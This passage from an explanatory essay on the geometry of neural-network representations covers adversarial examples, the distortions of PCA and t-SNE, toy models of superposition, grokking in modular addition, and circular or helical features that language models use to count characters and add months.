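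The mixture depended on the size of the change allowed. When each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 1, about 64% of the successful attacks moved the copies' answers by less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would. When each could change by up to 8, only 0.2% did. So both explanations are right about some attacks, and the fragile patterns dominate at the strength researchers most often test on these images. The test assumes that copies trained from different starting points learn the same patterns, which may not hold for every kind of network.

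Later studies suggest that the fragile patterns are more common and less helpful than they had seemed. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them throughout medical image data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs on which such patterns mislead standard networks. Networks trained to resist attacks do better on these photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues measured how many dimensions a network's class regions fill. They started from images of random noise, adjusted each one until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class, and applied the participation ratio to the results. For a standard network, the images for one class filled over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image has part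 of that region close by. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best network's regions filled about 250 dimensions on small images whose real classes fill about 10.

This pattern is a correlation, since nobody had trained the networks to shrink these regions. The two measurements also overlap. If a tiny change to random noise is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the adjusted images are still mostly noise and would fill nearly every dimension anyway. The result describes the vulnerability well but does not identify what in training produces it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose interference between features that share dimensions as another contributing cause, and write that researchers have reached no consensus on the basic mechanism. Salvatore and colleagues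 observe that after a decade of work, networks are still much easier to fool than people.

### What flat pictures lose

Researchers often plot activations as dots on a page, coloured by class. The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. A flat picture keeps the first two directions and drops the rest. If the points varied equally in 20 directions, the picture would keep 10% of the variance, and with 4,096 equal directions it would keep 0.05%. Real data usually vary more in some directions than in others, so PCA may keep more than this. But two points that differ only in the dropped directions land on the same spot, and a curve that winds through many dimensions, such as the one some language models use to count the characters in a line, may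 appear to cross itself.

Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange the dots so that neighbours in the original space stay neighbours on the page. In effect, they pull neighbours together and push other points apart. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains why these methods don't try to reproduce distances. Points in a high-dimensional space tend to be about equally far apart, but at most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can. Any flat drawing of a thousand such points therefore has to put some pairs much too close together and others much too far apart.

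The results can mislead. According to *FUnc-SNE* (2025), t-SNE and UMAP discard the largest-scale structure to show finer groups, so the gaps between distant groups on the page mean little. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) reports that t-SNE can show clusters that do not exist. It can also miss real ones, according to *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025). That paper also cites a theoretical result that, for almost all possible inputs, any method of drawing data in a fixed small number of dimensions must misrepresent which points are near each other.

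Balestriero and colleagues used eight methods, including t-SNE, to draw the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions. No corner of a cube lies between the others, yet every drawing showed many of the corners surrounded by others.

Compression that preserves distances is possible, but not down to two dimensions. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that $N$ points fit into

$$k \ge \frac{24}{3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3}\ln N$$

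dimensions with every distance correct to within a fraction $\varepsilon$, however many dimensions they started with. For 10,000 points and an error of 20%, $k$ is about 2,100. A computer can work with the compressed points, but a person can no more picture 2,100 dimensions than 150,528. Flat pictures are still useful for noticing a possible group or curve, which a researcher can then check by measuring distances in the full space.

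### Whether seeing is necessary for understanding

The results above don't require anyone to visualize the space. The formulas for inner products and distances are the same for 4,096 coordinates as for three. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is a Manifold?* (2025), "space" meant physical space until the 1800s. In the middle of that century, Bernhard Riemann's work turned it into an abstract object with precise definitions, which let mathematicians study higher dimensions rigorously.

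The inability to picture high-dimensional spaces is probably not the main obstacle to understanding networks, since most of these calculations take only a few lines. Visual intuition does help people decide what to calculate, and a wrong picture can mislead them for years. The early guess that adversarial examples came from extreme non-linearity may be an example, though later evidence suggests it was not entirely wrong. Algebra also leaves some questions unanswered, such as the maximum number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space.

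Suppose a space stores $m$ features as directions, but only $s$ of them are active at any time. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theorem showing that, if the directions are suitably spread out, a computer can recover exactly which features are active and how strongly, even when the number of dimensions is only a modest multiple of $s\log(m/s)$. The number of features can therefore be far larger than the number of dimensions. But as Levine says, the computer needs a list of the directions. A trained network comes without one, which suggests that the harder problem is finding the directions. Researchers have to work them out at the same time as the features' strengths, from the activations alone.

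## Small networks taken apart completely

Researchers don't have to search for a network's features if they choose the features themselves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) took this approach with networks small enough to draw on paper, and showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. Other researchers trained small networks on arithmetic and then worked out how the weights produce the answers.

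### More features than dimensions

The input to the toy network is a list of invented features, $x$. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of activations, $h$, and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. To read a feature back, the network takes the inner product of $h$ with that direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. In some experiments, errors on certain features are weighted more heavily.

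The result depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely they are active. Elhage and colleagues gave one network five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in a pentagon. Features of real data seem to be sparse too, since most parts of a photograph contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

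The simplest case of superposition stores two features in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is active, $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers it, and if only the second is active, $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ does. If both equal 1, $h$ is zero and both are lost. When each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, so it adds little to the average loss. The ReLU is essential because any purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly as they become sparser (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

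Larger toy networks also arrange their features in regular shapes. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. The fractions clustered at 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedrons and 2/5 for pentagons. Similar shapes solve a classic problem about how electrons spread out on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regularity was at least partly specific to their toy model.

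### Errors that appear only in combination

The pentagon's five directions, numbered 1 to 5 in order, each have length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs have an inner product of cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, features 2 and 5 each read 0.31 even though they are inactive. A bias of −0.31 cancels this false signal, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to 0.

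| Active features | Readings on features 1 to 5 | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, both neighbours of feature 2 are active. Feature 2 is inactive but reads 0.62, and a false signal of 0.31 remains after the bias is applied. The two active features partly cancel each other, so neither appears in the output. In trained networks, the directions are slightly longer, so a lone feature reads close to 1 instead of 0.69, but the false signal is larger too. If the length and bias are set so that a lone feature reads exactly 1, the false signal is 0.45.

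Testing the five features one at a time would reveal no false signals. Of the ten possible pairs, the network also handles the five pairs of neighbours correctly, but it fails on the other five. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 1% of inputs contain one of the failing pairs and no other active feature, so training puts little pressure on the network to avoid these failures. A tester could try all ten pairs in this network, but with 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or more.

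Two dimensions are unusually crowded, though. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 0.016, so the overlaps from about 20 active features would have to add together to produce a reading of 0.31. Such errors would then require larger and rarer combinations of features, making them even harder to find by testing.

### Interference that helps

When features 1 and 2 are active together, each has an output of 1, compared with 0.69 when feature 1 is active alone. Their overlap makes the output more accurate, so a network could benefit from placing features side by side if they often occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw such arrangements when the network had no room to put correlated features at right angles, but they mostly treated interference as noise for the ReLU to remove.

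In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of network on real text. Their features were 10,000 common words, each marked as present or absent in a passage from Wikipedia. Words that appear together did improve one another's readings. For example, "December" contributed to the reading for "Christmas". "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were almost unreadable when presented alone, but the network recovered them fairly well in real passages. In 81% of test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the result. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed "Beatles" in passages about similar subjects that did not mention the band.

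Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of superposition. In linear superposition, features overlap but a weighted sum of the activations can still recover them, because the overlaps follow correlations in the data. In non-linear superposition, recovering the features requires a non-linear function such as a ReLU. The months of the year were in linear superposition, and a linear readout recovered 98% of their variance. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a looser test for linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear readout.

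The linear form also has an advantage under weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, because it needs smaller weights overall. If a network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each feature needs a direction about 1 unit long, so the sum of the squared weights grows with the number of features. If the network uses correlations instead, the sum only needs to be about as large as the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum is roughly 200 instead of 10,000. Prieto and colleagues found more of the linear form when they used weight decay or very few dimensions, but they have no complete theory of when each form dominates.

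In the original toy model, the directions for different features spread apart, but with real text, the directions for related words cluster together. A large overlap between two directions may therefore reflect a relationship in the data.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

An attacker can create combinations of features that rarely occur in a network's usual inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 features each overlap by 0.05 with a target feature. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, though each change alone adds only 0.005. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack.

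Gorton and Lewis extended this test in toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and vulnerability to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. The researchers then included attacks in training, which made the networks harder to fool and reduced superposition. This suggests that superposition and vulnerability each affect the other, at least in toy networks.

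The evidence from real networks is weaker because nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis measured how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations of the image classifier ResNet18, on the assumption that more superposition makes this harder. Activations from versions trained to resist attacks were easier to reconstruct. Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a simpler one raised it only to 128.

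Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, though they acknowledge that their experiments cannot measure how much it contributes. Their result for ResNet18 also fits the explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave. If training against attacks makes a network discard faint, fragile patterns, the network will have fewer features to store, and less superposition could be a side effect of its improved resistance to attacks rather than the cause. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to change superposition in a real network while keeping its features the same.

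### Learning to add long after memorising

Elhage and colleagues mostly built toy models that only store features and read them back, though they also trained some to compute absolute values in superposition. A better-known study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), examines a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which equals 126, or 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

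Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the training examples. Further training seemed to achieve nothing for thousands of passes through the data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

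The finished network represents each number as an angle. For a chosen whole number $k$, called a frequency, it places the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k$ is $k/113$ of a full turn, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two rotations, which wraps around automatically. Since the network stores cosines and sines rather than the angles themselves, it uses two identities from school trigonometry. For two numbers at the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they are:

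$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

One of the network's frequencies is 14, at which each step of 1 moves about 44.6 degrees around the circle. The number 55 lands at 293.1 degrees, with cosine 0.392 and sine −0.920. 71 lands at 286.7 degrees, with cosine 0.288 and sine −0.958. The first identity gives 0.392 × 0.288 − 0.920 × 0.958 = −0.768, and the second gives −0.640. These are the cosine and sine of 219.8 degrees, which is where 13 lands.

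The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum. The correct answer, 13, scores 1. But at this frequency 5 and 21 lie only about 3 degrees from 13, and each scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while 5 and 21 each score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else reduced its already tiny loss by 70%. Although the network has 512 neurons, the calculation depends on ten directions in their activation space, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network do worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

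The network needs the cosines and sines for its calculation, and plotting them against each other produces this circle. Correlations in the data explain the clusters of related words in Prieto and colleagues' networks, but they cannot explain the circle, because every pair of numbers appears equally often. In a similar addition network, Prieto and colleagues kept only these coordinates of the input numbers' representations and accuracy stayed at 94%, while removing them cut accuracy to 3%.

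### A sudden change with a gradual cause

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they looked for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They tested each copy using only the five frequencies, then tested it on the training examples with those frequencies removed. The results showed three phases of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circular mechanism, although its answers to unseen pairs hardly improved. Over the next 4,600 passes, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

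Weight decay drives the change because the circular solution works with smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never stopped memorising. Barez and colleagues describe a later theory in which the two solutions compete. The theory correctly predicted a new effect called ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

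Grokking shows that an abrupt change in behaviour can have a gradual cause that researchers can measure. But Nanda and colleagues worked out what to measure by studying the finished network, so they could not have used those measurements to predict the change the first time it happened. They write that they have no general way to predict when such changes will happen.

The result of training is also partly arbitrary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that frequencies compete inside each neuron during training, and that the random starting weights largely decide which one dominates. Each neuron alone gives a noisy, biased signal, and the errors cancel only across a balanced group. Gradient descent does not have to find waves just because they can solve the problem, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work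 had not fully explained why it does.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same task might use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They used the name "clock" for the method Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported a second method, the "pizza", in networks whose attention was fixed regardless of the input. The clock method requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention makes easier. The pizza method uses only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute.

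On an ordinary clock face, the pizza method would add two hours by finding the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies on the line from the centre to 2. For 12 and 4 it lies on the same line, and for 7 and 9 it lies on the extension of that line towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, so a midpoint on the line through 2 and 8 gives the answer 4. The method fails for opposite hours because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 5 and 11 add up to 4, while 6 and 12 add up to 6, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

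At each frequency, the pizza's score for an answer $c$ therefore has an extra factor that shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle:

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart. In a network without adjustable attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained 75%. That network answered 32.8% of questions correctly using one circle and 91.4% using three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not fully analyse.

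Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed the central result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. In both kinds of network, the activations before the ReLU formed nearly the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The pizza method should produce a disc, whereas the clock method should produce a circle. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. McCracken and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a single description of both networks in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies identify one number, much as the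 Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from several of its remainders.

Zhong and colleagues still measured differences between the two networks' outputs, so the networks are not identical. Whether they use different algorithms depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. They use the same one if it is described only as "turn numbers into waves, combine them and compare". The two exclusive-or networks are a clearer example of different methods producing matching test results.

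### From toy networks to large ones

These dissections prove that gradient descent can store more features than there are dimensions. They also prove that it can produce a compact general method that nobody programmed, long before test results improve. But toy networks with invented features cannot establish how often these things happen in a large language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the work on correlated words has since shown that one prominent result, the neat polygons, depended on unrealistic data.

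The modular-addition network is the better test of what it takes to understand a network completely. The task has an exact definition, the network has one layer, and Nanda and colleagues could check every possible input, but they still needed a great deal of manual work to explain it. Their explanation passed its ablation tests, yet McCracken and colleagues later revised its description of the neurons, finding that those in the first layer respond to simple sums of waves rather than to products. The ablation tests had shown that the five frequencies mattered, but not exactly how the neurons combined them. Explanations of larger networks, which researchers can test on only a small share of inputs, deserve at least as much caution.

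Here too, finding the right description was harder than handling many dimensions. Once Nanda and colleagues knew to look for waves, a few lines of trigonometry were enough. A language model's behaviour may not have such a short description. There are also no settled rules for when a finding about one model's mechanism should hold for another, though *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes criteria. Until the field settles on rules, researchers have to look for each mechanism again in the large model itself.

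## Curves and circles found inside language models

Much of the research on large models assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction. The search for chess concepts in AlphaZero relied on this, and so did the steering that made GPT-4o answer like a villain. This assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides into two claims. The first is that every feature in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that the model's state at any moment is a sum of a small number of these features.

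A circle can place every day of the week between the days before and after it, whereas a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbours at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order.

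Two separate features can look like one shape when plotted together, so Engels and colleagues defined when a two-dimensional feature can't be split into two one-dimensional ones. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so a position on a map counts as two features. On a circle of radius 1, the coordinates satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, so the circle counts as a single two-dimensional feature.

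### From a suspected quantity to a tested shape

Researchers usually begin with a quantity they suspect a model represents. They collect texts in which it takes many values and record the activations at one point in the network. For each value $c$, they calculate the average activation, $\mu_c$. Texts that share a value differ in most other ways, so the effects of their subject and style tend to cancel out. Principal component analysis then finds a lower-dimensional space in which the averages may trace a curve.

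A curve found this way does not show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of Engels and colleagues' 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Researchers therefore intervene. They can ablate the small space and see which predictions suffer. Or they can steer, replacing one value's average with another's:

$$h' = h - \mu_c + \mu_{c'}$$

The rest of the activation $h$ stays the same. If the output changes to match the new value $c'$, the model uses the information in those averages.

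### Counting characters without seeing them

Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width even though no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had already explained in detail how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this. A manifold is a curve or surface that looks straight or flat up close, however much it bends overall. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. A person can see the margin, but a language model receives a sequence of tokens with no lengths attached.

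In an example from the archival version of Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), no line may exceed 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

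The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and put in new ones, limiting lines to maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. The researchers then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for every character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance of these averages. In that space the 150 points lie in order along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

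Ablating this space had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the model uses the curve and that it uses the space for little else.

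### Why a good linear probe did not prove a straight line

A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activations, can be accurate even though the model stores the count along a curve rather than a straight line. The researchers trained one on the residual stream after layer 1, and it reached an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count.

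A linear probe can predict a count accurately even when the points representing the counts lie on a curve. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 are placed at equal steps along half a circle, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees, so that the height of each point is the sine of its angle. A linear probe that uses only the height predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, because height rises steadily with the count and flattens only near the ends. A high R² therefore shows that some direction roughly tracks the count, but it does not measure how far the points bend away in other directions.

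Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a line would be a poor way for the model to represent the count. The first is that neighbouring counts need a minimum gap to stay distinguishable, so on a line the activation for 150 would have to be far larger than the activation for 1. But transformers rescale their activations during processing, which removes most differences in length. Activations on a curve can all have about the same length and still be well separated. The second reason concerns what the model has to do next with the count.

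### Rotating one curve against another

To compute how much room is left, the model compares the current count with the widths of earlier lines, which it stores at the line-break tokens on a second curve. Attention heads make this comparison. A head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, then takes the inner product of the current token's vector with each of the others. The larger the product, the more information the head copies from that earlier token.

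A circle shows the principle, although the model's own curves have more twists. Place count $i$ at the angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at the angle $\theta k$. The head's weights can rotate the first circle by a fixed amount, $\theta\varepsilon$, before the comparison. The inner product is then

$$\cos\big(\theta(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The inner product is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. This would not work if the count and the width were each represented along a straight line, because the inner product would just multiply the two numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100 with 8 characters left, while a count of 90 and a width of 150 would give a much larger product, 13,500, even though 60 characters are left.

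Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights line up each count with a slightly larger width, so each head responds strongly as the margin approaches. One head is not precise enough, because its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. Several heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances near the margin. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others.

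Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not about 91% of the time.

To count characters, several early heads estimate the position from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The researchers did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, and they describe the last stage as only partly explained.

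### Illusions built from the mechanism

A correct account of a mechanism should help people break it. Gurnee and colleagues found that some counting heads that normally link one line break to the previous one also respond to the characters "@@". In files that record changes to source code, "@@" marks a place from which counting might sensibly restart. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, where it has no such meaning, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

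They then tried 180 two-character sequences. The original probability of a line break was 0.79, and a break remained the top prediction with most sequences. A few had a much larger effect, and most of those were also markers used in code. The effect on the prediction correlated with how much the sequence diverted the counting heads' attention from the previous line break. The researchers compare this to optical illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. This result is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the researchers used their knowledge of the heads to find an input that people probably wouldn't have thought of otherwise.

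### Mixed results in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study using models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes on every layer.

| Model | Best probe R² | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12–20%, depending on size |
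| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 64% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.74 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 78% |

The stronger models again had smooth curves with the positions in order, and three dimensions captured at least 94% of the variance. The best layer came after the first two in every model, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had found the count within Claude's first two layers. Size did not explain which models succeeded. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, a gap T-Tech attributes to differences in training data.

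A probe can read the position about equally well from both Pythia models, but one predicts line breaks far better than the other, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model makes good use of the information. T-Tech ran no ablations. The curves in the stronger models complete a turn about every 155 positions, close to the width of the lines, but T-Tech used only one line width, so it is unclear whether the turn depends on the width.

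### August plus six

Engels and colleagues found evidence that some models use the calendar circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to add an interval to a starting day or month, then moved that day or month to another point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The models therefore use the circle to represent the starting day or month in the calculation. How they then add the interval remained unclear.

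In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked what month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. They had tested the obvious guess that the model rotates the circle, as Nanda and colleagues' small network does when it adds modulo 113, and found that it does not.

To locate the calculation, the researchers first searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between two questions with predictable results. For instance, swapping in the starting month from a question about October should change the answer to "two months after April" from June to December. They could swap both the month and the interval cleanly just before the block of neurons in layer 18. Just after it, they could swap the answer instead. But they detected no circle of months at that position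 until layers 22 to 25, so the model had already combined the two inputs without one.

Swapping activations between different kinds of question then showed that the activation for a month question contains the ordinary sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, from a question about six months after August into a plain addition prompt, the model answered 14. Swaps in this second direction gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers 100 too high, such as 114, as correct, and never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, even though both correspond to September.

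This also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gave the wrong month for long intervals, such as twenty months after October. The swaps showed that it had still calculated the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of trials with such questions. The error came afterwards, when it turned the number into a month.

### Numbers on several circles at once

The addition uses circles too, but they belong to ordinary decimal numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* had described them a year earlier. In that study, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number $a$ with a straight line and four circles:

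$$\left[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the number rises as it goes round. On addition problems, replacing GPT-J's activation for a number with the nearest point on a fitted helix restored most of the full activation's effect, and more of it than the same number of principal components did. The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers.

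Llama's layer 18 computes a smaller sum on each circle. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, whose researchers took part in the study, works through 6 + 8 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle of period 20, which completes the example.

| Period of circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
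| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Each of the first three circles puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same point, because its positions repeat every ten steps. The circle of period 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24, and the circles of period 50 and 100 distinguish larger numbers. The circles with short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which lie close together on those with long periods. On the circle of period 100, 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. Removing the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even shifted probability to the neighbouring wrong answers.

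Llama's addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Removing them cut its accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the layer left accuracy at 86%. Each of the 28 belongs to one circle and behaves similarly whether the question is about numbers, hours, days or months.

The steering results are less complete. Feucht and colleagues could change the month in the model's answer by setting the circles to a new sum, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. They suggest that these features alone may not override what happens later in the network. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for the same reason. The researchers did not explain how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied this mechanism in only one model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) recovered the circles in the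 same model with newly trained probes, and reports that further training made the circles in layer 18 sharper.

### Why the months form a circle at all

If Llama does not add months by rotating their circle, something else must explain why it has one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to the text that models learn from. They start with word embeddings, a simple kind of language model that gives every word one vector, $w_i$, and learns only from how often words appear near each other. After training, roughly,

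$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities. The right-hand side is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.

Suppose this quantity depends only on the interval between two dates. In an invented example with four seasons, let it be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for adjacent seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these inner products, and they form a square with the seasons in order around it. The shape follows from the fact that spring is as close to summer as autumn is to winter, without anyone building the cycle of the year into the model.

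For the twelve months, Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates are waves. The strongest pair of coordinates completes one cycle a year, which makes the circle. Weaker pairs complete two or more cycles and add ripples. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open, rippled curve. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, which is another reason linear probes can recover a date from a curved representation.

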